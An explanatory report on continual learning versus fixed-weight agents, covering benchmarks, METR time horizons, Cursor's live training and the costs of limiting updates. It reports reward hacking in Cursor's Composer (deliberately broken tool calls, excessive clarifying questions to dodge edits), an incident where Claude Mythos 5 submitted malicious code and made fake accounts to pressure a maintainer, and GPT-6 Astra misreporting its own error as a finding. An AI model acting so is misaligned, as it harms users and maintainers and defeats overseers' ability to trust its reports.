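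**An agent's own actions.** In the last test, agents worked in a copy of Gmail and similar apps on chains of linked steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success on three-step Gmail chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen3-8B on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success from zero to 40%. These results are hard to compare because the fine-tuned model learned from over a thousand successful runs, while the playbook was built from about 30 chains, with no separate test set. Almost all ten-step chains failed, with or without learning.

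Longer context windows did not help here. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which has a million-token window, completed 7% of the three-step Gmail chains, while DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 30% with a window an eighth of the size. The models differ in other ways, but the researchers suspect that agents struggle to use a long record even when it fits in the window.

The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings and that models need real learning. Their results support this most strongly for slow drift and for learning several domains without separate files. They used one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and each weight update took only about 16 training steps per stage. A stronger model might use notes better, and longer training might improve the weight updates.

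Developers can combine the two approaches. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a method that trains the weights by reinforcement learning while repeatedly revising the prompt. Over three tasks in a row, it averaged 49% to 51%, more than every version of reinforcement learning the researchers tried. Those versions included one that replayed old examples and one that penalised the model for moving far from its original weights. Revising the prompt just once per task recovered most of the difference.

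### The same board game, again and again

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents get better at a hard task just by repeating it and keeping notes. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, covers the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. A person needs two to four hours to play that part, and the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training. Agents get the rules, a card database and a map, and can score up to 21 objectives.

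In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), agents played the game 10 or 30 times, knowing that only the last fifth of their games would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games and stayed far below an experienced human player's 20 objectives. Newer models did better than those from a year earlier only because they started higher. Gemini rushed through several of its last practice games to reach the ones that counted.

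The agents made basic mistakes. In this game, damage (called fatigue) removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round and lasts about 15 rounds a day, while a player choosing at random takes 3.5 and lasts about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and lasted fewer than eight, and practice did not lower their fatigue per round. They also tried few decks, although the choice of deck can double the achievable score. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's strategy guide, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more explicit guide later helped more.

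Those results are out of date. Epoch AI's current benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that since the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best. Over the summer, Epoch AI had recruited and paid 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 finished. Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's profile of a researcher who works on the benchmark. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card that earlier models had used, but not to its full potential. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI has since banned the card.

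High scores do not show that practice helped, so Epoch AI also measures learning directly. It takes an agent's better score in the last two of ten games and subtracts the better score of a fresh agent that plays only two. In July this difference was around zero or negative. By October it was five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting, and between two and three for other leading models. Epoch AI attributes the increase to better note-taking. Playing 18 games instead of 10 added little, so the agents may learn what they can early.

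A longer context did not reliably improve scores. When Epoch AI made models summarise their history at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of their context windows, Claude Fable 5 scored about 12 percentage points worse, but GPT-5.5 scored about 13 points better. Of the models tested, only the Fable series clearly gained from keeping the longer history.

Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, and thought the set-up was limiting the agents' performance. Epoch AI accepted much of that criticism but declined to force agents to tidy their notes, because it wants to measure whether they do so unprompted. The benchmark has no version in which an agent's weights change between games, so it cannot show whether training on the first eight games would work better than keeping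 notes.

Agents also learn quickly in shorter tasks. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments and counts the actions it needs to work each one out. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra solved levels in fewer actions than the human baseline.

### What text can carry

An agent with fixed weights can already learn the facts of a workplace, and it can use facts in its context more flexibly than a model can use facts learned through ordinary fine-tuning. It can also learn procedures if it gets feedback on whether each attempt worked. These facts and procedures include much of what Patel's editors know about his preferences and most of what a programmer would want Claude Code to remember.

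The editors also learned what the audience responded to, which is closer to the test on company filings, where each outcome is mostly luck and the lesson shows only across hundreds of cases. GEPA and ACE failed to put such a lesson into words, while SDFT and Cartridges, which train on the cases, did a little better. In the Gmail test, both kinds of learning failed on tasks with many dependent steps, so updating the weights is not an obvious remedy there.

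No experiment here supports Patel's strongest claim, that some skills cannot pass through notes at all. The closest is competition mathematics, where GRPO beat GEPA by a tiny margin. In July, agents on EBR-bench replayed the game 30 times and learned nothing, which looked like good support for the claim, but three months later newer models were learning from the same kind of notes. Their developers had changed the weights between releases, and the new models were better at learning without further weight changes.

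## How far agents with fixed weights have got

The models that learned from their notes on EBR-bench were new releases. Since early 2025, new models have also handled far longer tasks than their predecessors, although companies rarely change a model's weights once it is in use. Fixed weights have therefore not stopped autonomy from growing. It is harder to tell whether they have slowed it, because the best-known measure of progress leaves out most of what a worker learns on the job.

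### A measure in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. It pays skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it may use an expert's estimate.
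2. It gives the agent the same task, generally with the same instructions and tools, and runs it six separate times.
3. Software scores the results, and people review any run that looks like cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time *t*.

The curve has the form

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *b* ln *t*)</sup>)

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted separately for each agent. The chance is one half when *a* = *b* ln *t*, so the 50% horizon is e<sup>*a*/*b*</sup>. The number *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 4<sup>1/*b*</sup>. If *b* is 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a three-hour horizon at 80%.

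An agent with a two-hour horizon can have much better than even odds on some two-hour tasks and much worse on others. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and a thousand one-hour problems done in a row still count as one-hour work. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results.

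METR deliberately gives people and agents little background. It compares its two-hour tasks to work a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and expects someone who already knows the project to be quicker. This makes the test of skill fair, but removes the advantage a person gains from months in a job. A rising time horizon therefore can't show how much agents lose by not learning as employees do.

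### From an hour to a working week

When METR published its first results in March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours. The estimate was still under an hour because the model failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. The essay argues against drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples.

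By January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, with METR's 95% range running from under two hours to over twenty. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that month that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

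The ranges were so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an enlarged set as nearly saturated. When METR (2026) introduced that set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours with this set are unreliable.

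In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 59 minutes to 40 hours takes a little over five doublings, which fits that pace over the twenty months between the two reports, although METR used different tasks.

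The times humans need for the new tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a reported horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

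Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. A tenfold increase from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than one from thirty minutes to five hours. The growth since early 2025 has been at task lengths above thirty minutes, so it can't be explained by that easier range.

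METR doesn't say in its description of its method whether weights stay fixed, but its runs are independent, so an agent can't use what it learned in one run to do better in the next. The horizon grew because developers released new models with better weights, possibly trained on what earlier models did in deployment. The trend is good evidence that agents can gain autonomy without weight updates in use, but it doesn't show how far one set of weights would get if nobody ever replaced it.

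### Proofs found over several days

Some agents have also worked for days in a row. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

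If every agent ran the whole time, the agents together did about a century of continuous work, but none worked for more than four days. Unless OpenAI retrained the model along the way, the agents could share discoveries only through text, code and other files. How much they did alone is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents still did a great deal, but people supplied the direction.

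The number of agents and hours doesn't show whether the weights stayed fixed. OpenAI controls its own models and could have trained one during the run. O'Neill reports that Cursor tests a new version every five hours, which suggests that 88 hours would leave time for several rounds of training.

The second case more likely involved fixed weights. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), the startup's research system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. A company usually can't retrain another company's model, though Anthropic could have done so. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture,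 wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

Byrnes accepted that a model with frozen weights could do an eight-hour programming task, and he expected it to struggle most with inventing a new field. Proving a famous conjecture falls somewhere between the two. If the weights were fixed in these runs, both went well beyond the programming task, though neither tests his main prediction.

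Fixed weights don't prevent an agent from taking harmful action on its own. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model attacked again when the institute replayed the scenario, so the behaviour did not depend on anything it had learned while in use.

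### Work that an employer would accept

Agents have done much less well on ordinary office work. Epoch AI has been trying to automate its own office work. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, gave AI a set of tasks from his job, and it failed all of them. Epoch AI then put together a larger set of tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the AI's work by the standards it applies to employees.

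*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with work that met 65% of the checklist items on average. The models may have met the easier items and missed the hard ones, so this doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to automation. All the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

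In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None met the employee standard either, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks.

The score leaves out a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI dropped from the collection because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The organisation now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average score will understate how much of the work AI has taken over.

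OpenAI has measured agents on its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. A second *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examined how agents were affecting that work. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model.

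These figures are consistent with the intern announcement only if "can" means "sometimes does". They are also far below the working week shown on METR's chart. Naam (2026) emphasizes this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Faisal reports that Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long.

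Naam's comparison is weaker on one side, where METR did not measure the horizons and he estimated them from Epoch AI's general index. He acknowledges the objections that the index may be a poor guide and that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. Even so, a much smaller correction would leave a large gap.

OpenAI's two figures can be reconciled. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably around two or three hours, roughly ten times their 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This wide gap means a low *b* in METR's formula, so success declines slowly as tasks get longer. Agents must then be failing many short tasks for reasons largely unrelated to length.

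Agents that can't do a whole job may still speed it up. In the METR trial that Patel cited to Amodei, AI tools slowed developers down, but the trial used models from early 2025. According to METR's progress report, more recent models appear to speed developers up, but METR can't tell by how much, partly because some developers declined to include work that they expected AI to accelerate. In November 2026, a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

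### Missing experience or poor judgment

Patel would explain the gap between tests and jobs by saying that agents haven't learned the job. One failure at Epoch AI fits this well. Fable 5.1 received many examples of the organisation's graphic style and still produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch AI designer made a simple one. Mowshowitz had recommended saved examples to teach a model somebody's taste, but here they were not enough. Nobody has tried training the model on the same examples to see whether that would work better.

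When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A competent researcher should notice that mistake on the first day, before learning anything about Epoch AI, so it looks more like the poor judgment and weak self-checking that Schulman described than a lack of learning on the job.

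METR's newest tasks also suggest that models are weak at judgment. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs, none of which they considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that software can't check a choice of research direction, which makes reinforcement learning hard to apply. Within a year, though, the best performance on evaluation design went from what METR called "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". That improvement came from the release of new models such as Claude Opus 5.5, not from a model practising at METR.

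A model that designs a useless evaluation for METR may have poor judgment, or it may lack the knowledge of METR's needs that a researcher would pick up over several months there. Scores on the task can't distinguish the two explanations, and neither can comparing successive releases, because developers change many things at once.

Most of agents' successes on long tasks come from fields that suit a worker without lasting memory. Programmers keep their work in files, which is why Patel and Amodei disagreed about whether a codebase makes learning on the job unnecessary. Mathematicians write down definitions and intermediate results, and an agent can use a proof checker to find a wrong step immediately. The video editors in Patel's example have no equivalent. METR found that time horizons have grown similarly in other fields, but expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all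 valuable work. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

Nobody has published a comparison of the leading agents doing the same long job with and without weight updates during use, so it is unclear how much fixed weights limit them. Updates might have made the Navier–Stokes agents faster, made no difference, or damaged abilities they needed. The proofs are also successes that companies chose to announce, so they do not show how often similar runs fail.

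Agents would also need time to learn a job, because the knowledge it requires builds up at the pace of the people and events around them, however fast they read. The Navier–Stokes run lasted less than four days, whereas Patel's test involved an editor with six months' experience.

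## What withholding updates would cost users and researchers

No company yet sells an agent that has spent six months learning one person's job, so nobody can directly measure what users would lose without such agents. The nearest evidence comes from the few companies that already update a model's weights in response to use. Of these, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has published the most detail.

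### How Cursor trains on its users

Cursor began with Tab, its autocomplete model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer either accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or carries on typing, so every suggestion gets a verdict. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the scoring with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

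0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Training on these scores teaches the model to show nothing when the odds are worse than that.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and gained mainly by having fewer bad ones to ignore.

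In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor had extended the approach to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. The loop has five steps:

1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer and records how they respond to its work.
2. Software collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
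3. The training system works out how to adjust all the weights in light of the rewards, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and the loop starts again.

One round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. It works this fast because this kind of training works best on data from the version of the model being trained. Data from older versions makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

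A rule requiring scheduled and reviewed updates would restrict Cursor more than it might seem, because its updates need fresh data. Cursor already tests each version before release, as the rule would require. But if an outside reviewer took a week over each version, Cursor could make only one update a week from fresh data instead of up to 33.

### What the A/B test can show

Cursor ran an A/B test of the updated Composer 1.5 on users of Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. In an A/B test, different groups of users get different versions of a product at the same time, and the company compares the results. With the update, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

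If Cursor assigned users at random, the test is good evidence that the new version caused these differences, because the groups should otherwise be alike. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the length of the test or any margin of error. Companies are also more likely to publish tests that went well. The first two measures seem close to what the training rewarded, so they are the most likely to improve even if users' work does not.

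More importantly, the test compared an updated model with an older one. To measure the benefit of updating from use, Cursor would have to put the same computing power into ordinary training before release and compare the results. It would also help to know how many updates produced the 2.28% gain. That gain would be remarkable from one afternoon's update, but if it took a hundred, it would suggest that further updates would add little.

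Ordinary releases can also improve a coding assistant a good deal. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for Copilot increased by 20% the number of suggested characters that programmers accepted and kept, and raised the acceptance rate by 12%. These figures are not comparable with Cursor's, since the products and starting points differ and a new model can contain months of work.

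Cursor's own staff describe live training as a supplement. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, said that live training cannot build a model from scratch, because users won't give feedback on a model too weak to use. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides much of the computing infrastructure, called it the "cherry on top". When Composer 2.5 came out in May 2026, Cursor attributed the improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods.

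Users would also keep most of the price advantage of specialised models if weights stayed fixed in use. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 per task in its fast mode, while Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost $4.14, and the two scored almost the same on CursorBench. Cassano attributes Composer's low cost to specialisation, since Cursor can devote all of a smaller model's capacity to software engineering in one product. Cursor does most of that specialising before release.

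### When training rewards the wrong thing

Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, scores zero for showing nothing, which is better than it can expect from showing a suggestion that will probably fail. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back in those cases, but the same incentive caused trouble in Composer, which is supposed to do the work.

Cursor's Composer model calls tools to read files or run commands, and sometimes it gets the format of a call wrong. At first Cursor discarded sessions with broken calls from the training data, so they could never produce a negative reward. The model then learned to make a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as bad examples.

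In a less obvious case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it was not penalized for code it never wrote. Users do want questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward kept the model from asking more and more of them, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward formula, after which the rate settled.

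Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating riskier but also harder to get away with, since real users complain when their work does not get done. That is true of failures that users notice. A programmer who gets one unnecessary question will probably answer it, and only somebody watching the totals would see a problem. The share of edits that survive would rise if a model attempted only easy ones, so the 2.28% means little without the editing rate. A company that updates its model every few hours therefore has to pay people to keep watching it.

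### Other products that learn from use

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that, unlike Cursor, most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and give users a new model only every few months. GitHub replaced users' live reactions to Copilot's edit suggestions with a grader, a large reasoning model that scores the suggestions against written criteria. GitHub's staff revise the criteria after reading samples of the output. A limit on updating models in use would push other companies towards this method.

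As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not announced any general-purpose model whose weights change through use between releases. A company could make such changes without announcing them, although for Anthropic this would contradict its description of its model names as fixed snapshots.

Cursor itself is the nearest thing to an exception, because it now belongs to SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. In April 2026, SpaceX obtained the right to buy the company for $60 billion. DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (December 2026) reports that SpaceX has since renamed the tool. O'Neill described the five-hour loop as current practice in September, so a leading laboratory now probably owns a product that updates in use.

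Weight changes after release are much more common outside chatbots and coding agents. In June 2026 the machine-vision company MVTec added a continual learning feature to its software to help it adapt as production lines change, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026). Large recommendation systems also depend on regular retraining. *Weight Coding* (Subbian, 2026) describes a newer method at Pinterest, in which an AI agent edits the weights of an image-search model directly, tests each edit and builds on the ones that work. In live tests, users saved 8.4% to 10.7% more images from the edited source. The best edits improved an offline measure of search quality by 24%. A typical launch improves that measure by about 1%, which suggests that Cursor's gains of 2% or 3% are respectable for a mature product.

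Neither system raises the worry that prompted Amodei's suggestion, since an image-search model does not pursue goals over days of work. A limit covering all machine learning would impose large costs on companies like these and do little for safety.

### The Bosch study

The largest measured benefit comes from models that predict when factory machines will need maintenance. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses five years of maintenance records from Bosch, the German engineering company, covering 25 product configurations. Each new configuration changes the data, but older ones stay in production, so a model has to learn the new configuration without forgetting the others. Bosch's machines produce too much sensor data for the company to keep all of it and retrain from scratch each time.

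Feuerriegel compared continual learning methods, which are designed to limit forgetting, with models specific to one configuration, models that learn from each new observation, techniques for adapting a model to new conditions, and ordinary fine-tuning. The continual learning methods predicted better and scored more than 40% lower than the baselines on cost-related indicators.

The saving over a model that is never updated may well exceed 40%, because most of the baselines behind that figure also learn from new data. Feuerriegel does not list a model that Bosch trained once and never changed. The configuration-specific models come closest, because each can stay fixed once it has learned its own configuration, but every new configuration still requires new weights. One model trained on the first few configurations and then used on all 25 would probably have done worse.

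Twenty-five configurations in five years is about one every ten weeks. A company could keep up with that pace through scheduled, tested updates, and many AI companies already release new models that often. The study is strong evidence that somebody should update such a model regularly, but it does not show that the model needs to change as it works.

Regular updates also leave it uncertain how well a model will work in the next setting it meets. *Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2026) points out that most continual learning methods aim to preserve performance in conditions the model has already met. These methods may encourage the model to rely on shortcuts that fail in new settings, such as an object's colour when only its shape matters. The paper proposes methods that replay stored examples and favour patterns that hold in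 every setting so far. On six datasets, including manufacturing and medical data, they did better than existing methods in settings the model had not seen.

### What users pay for personal weights

Cursor pools everyone's feedback into one model. Teaching a model one customer's preferences, as Patel wants to, would require separate weights for each customer.

Serving separately updated weights to each customer costs more, because the company can no longer process many customers' requests together. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that a large model like DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently when it is writing more than 2,400 texts at once. A person with a private copy, served one text at a time, might use over 100 times as much computing power per token. A firm with 100 agents working at once would reach about 4% of the most efficient number.

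Patel's estimate applies to a full set of personal weights. Small added weights such as LoRA largely avoid the problem, because customers still share the main model. Users would then have to choose between small added weights, which are cheap but may not hold much, and a full personal set, which only large organisations can afford. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which fits Patel's prediction that big companies would benefit most.

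Distributing new weights takes fewer resources. A full copy of Composer's weights takes up about a terabyte, but according to Dzhulgakov the difference between one training step and the next can be about a twentieth of that size, and servers pause for about 30 seconds to swap versions.

Learning from one person's use also takes data. Cursor's loop uses billions of tokens per round because the feedback from any one session is so noisy, partly because the model gets only one attempt at each request. At the earlier estimate of 30,000 tokens of experience a day, one person would take about 90 years to produce a billion. In simulation, developers can have a model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, as GRPO does. A failed attempt there wastes some computing time, but in live training it affects a customer. Self-distillation needs far fewer examples, but they have to be good.

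A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code without losing anything. Patel expects that to end once a model improves with each session, because changing supplier would mean giving up a model with months of experience for one with none. Suppliers could then charge more. Notes are much easier to move, and Agrawal and colleagues found that even prompts evolved for one model can help another. So fixed weights protect customers from some of this lock-in, as long as the customer owns the notes.

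Patel also expects AI companies to press customers for their data. They might offer discounts to businesses that let models train on their sessions, and keep the best models from businesses that refuse. A law firm or a hospital could have to choose between its clients' privacy and a competent assistant. A confidential line is easy to delete from a file of notes, but much harder to remove from a model once training has spread its influence across the weights.

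### What fixed weights cost instead

Agents with fixed weights can still learn by keeping written notes, but rereading those notes adds to the cost of running them. Input already makes up about 70% of the cost of coding agents at Cursor, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) tests KEEL, a system that builds up written skills as an agent works, without changing its weights. Across three models, KEEL raised the share of tasks the agent completed by between 4.2 and 21.7 percentage points.

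The largest gain came with Claude Opus 4.6, whose success rate rose by about half, which implies an increase from roughly 43% to 65%. The average cost of a task rose from $0.19 to $0.80, mostly because the agent read and wrote more tokens. That is about $2.80 for each additional task completed, which is cheap if it saves half an hour of a programmer's time but expensive for sorting emails.

Whether training would be cheaper depends on the customer. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) proposes comparing an agent whose developers maintain only its surrounding software, or harness, with one whose model they also train. The total cost of either approach over *T* periods is

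*F* + Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> (*M*<sub>t</sub> + *G*<sub>t</sub> + *O*<sub>t</sub> + *N*<sub>t</sub>*c*<sub>t</sub> + *E*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *F* is the cost of setting up, *M* the staff time for maintenance and review, *G* the computing power for training, *O* fixed running costs, *N* the number of tasks, *c* the cost of serving each one, and *E* the cost of failures. Training increases *F* and *G*. It also increases *M*, because the developers still have to maintain the software and must retest the model after each change. It can reduce *c* and *E*.

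If training could give Opus 4.6 the same skills without the extra reading, it would save the full $0.61 a task. A firm with 1,000 tasks a month would save $610, which would hardly cover the staff time for choosing examples and testing the new weights. At 100,000 tasks a month, it would save $61,000, and training would probably pay for itself. So if personal updates worked well, a limit would cost the most to firms that repeat similar work on a large scale. Individuals would lose less money, but they would have to keep giving the same corrections.

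### Research with agents that do not learn

AI companies already use agents for research. Together, copies of one model may run more experiments in a week than a scientist does in a career, but if the model's weights are fixed, the copies keep only their notes from those experiments until the next release. Human researchers get much of their judgment from this kind of practice, including a sense of which results look too good to be true and which ideas aren't worth a month of work.

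It is uncertain how much lasting experience would improve the agents' judgment. In Patel's September 2026 discussion, Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. He said a model may write far more code than a person but doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive, because the work stalls wherever the model is weak. Learning on the job might shorten the cycle if users' corrections in that first month stayed with the model. It would help less with the models' weak self-checking, which he also blames.

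This matters because automated research could speed up AI development. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that leading laboratories say this is near. O'Neill set out the usual reasoning, that an agent only 0.1% better than every human at AI research could overcome every other bottleneck, because companies could run hundreds of thousands of copies at high speed. He questioned how close today's design is to the best learner that could run on a chip. Continual learning bears directly on that question, and a research agent that retained what it learned from each experiment would also be well placed to invent better ways of retaining it.

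People will therefore disagree about whether slower research is a cost. Amodei's principles for legislation include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and from that point of view, slowing down research agents is part of the purpose. But a biologist who wants an agent to learn how her laboratory prepares its slides would just have a worse tool. A limit on general-purpose models would affect both AI research and work like hers, since both would use the same models.

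The effects of the limit also depend on whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If the limit applied only at release, a company's own agents could learn from its researchers every day during such months, while scientists elsewhere worked with frozen copies. The limit would then hurt universities and small companies the most and do little to slow the AI laboratories' automated research. Even a limit that covered internal use would face competitive pressure, because every rival would gain from dropping it.

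### Studies that could continue

A limit on deployed models would not affect most of the research in this field. Shenfeld and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and the Google group behind the sleep framework all trained copies of models in the laboratory and tested them on prepared material. Janetzky and colleagues trained theirs on a series of settings and tested them on a new one without further updates. Feuerriegel worked from recorded data. Researchers could still run the missing comparison between notes and weight updates on one long job, if the job was a simulation or a copy of real work.

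Studies that depend on real users would be harder to do. Cursor's and Pinterest's A/B tests both involved changing a product's weights while people were using it. Cursor turned to live training because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving it instructions. Sutton and Javed object more strongly to simulation, calling synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Under a strict limit, their company, Oak Lab, could still invent and publish learning algorithms, but it could not let a customer's agent use them at work, and investors might see little reason to fund the research.

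## What fixed weights do for safety testing and alignment

Fixed weights have these drawbacks, but they would keep models as they were when tested. Developers and government institutes run safety tests on one set of weights before release. If those weights never change, the results describe the model that people use. The value of this depends on how much a model's behavior changes when its weights do, and on whether anyone could predict the change.

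### How test results go out of date

Fazl Barez uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain the problem in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026). The developers train CodeBot, freeze its weights, and test whether it refuses to write malicious software, how much it can help someone exploit a known security flaw, and whether the code it writes is secure. CodeBot passes, and people use the same weights for months. When the developers make a second version, they test again.

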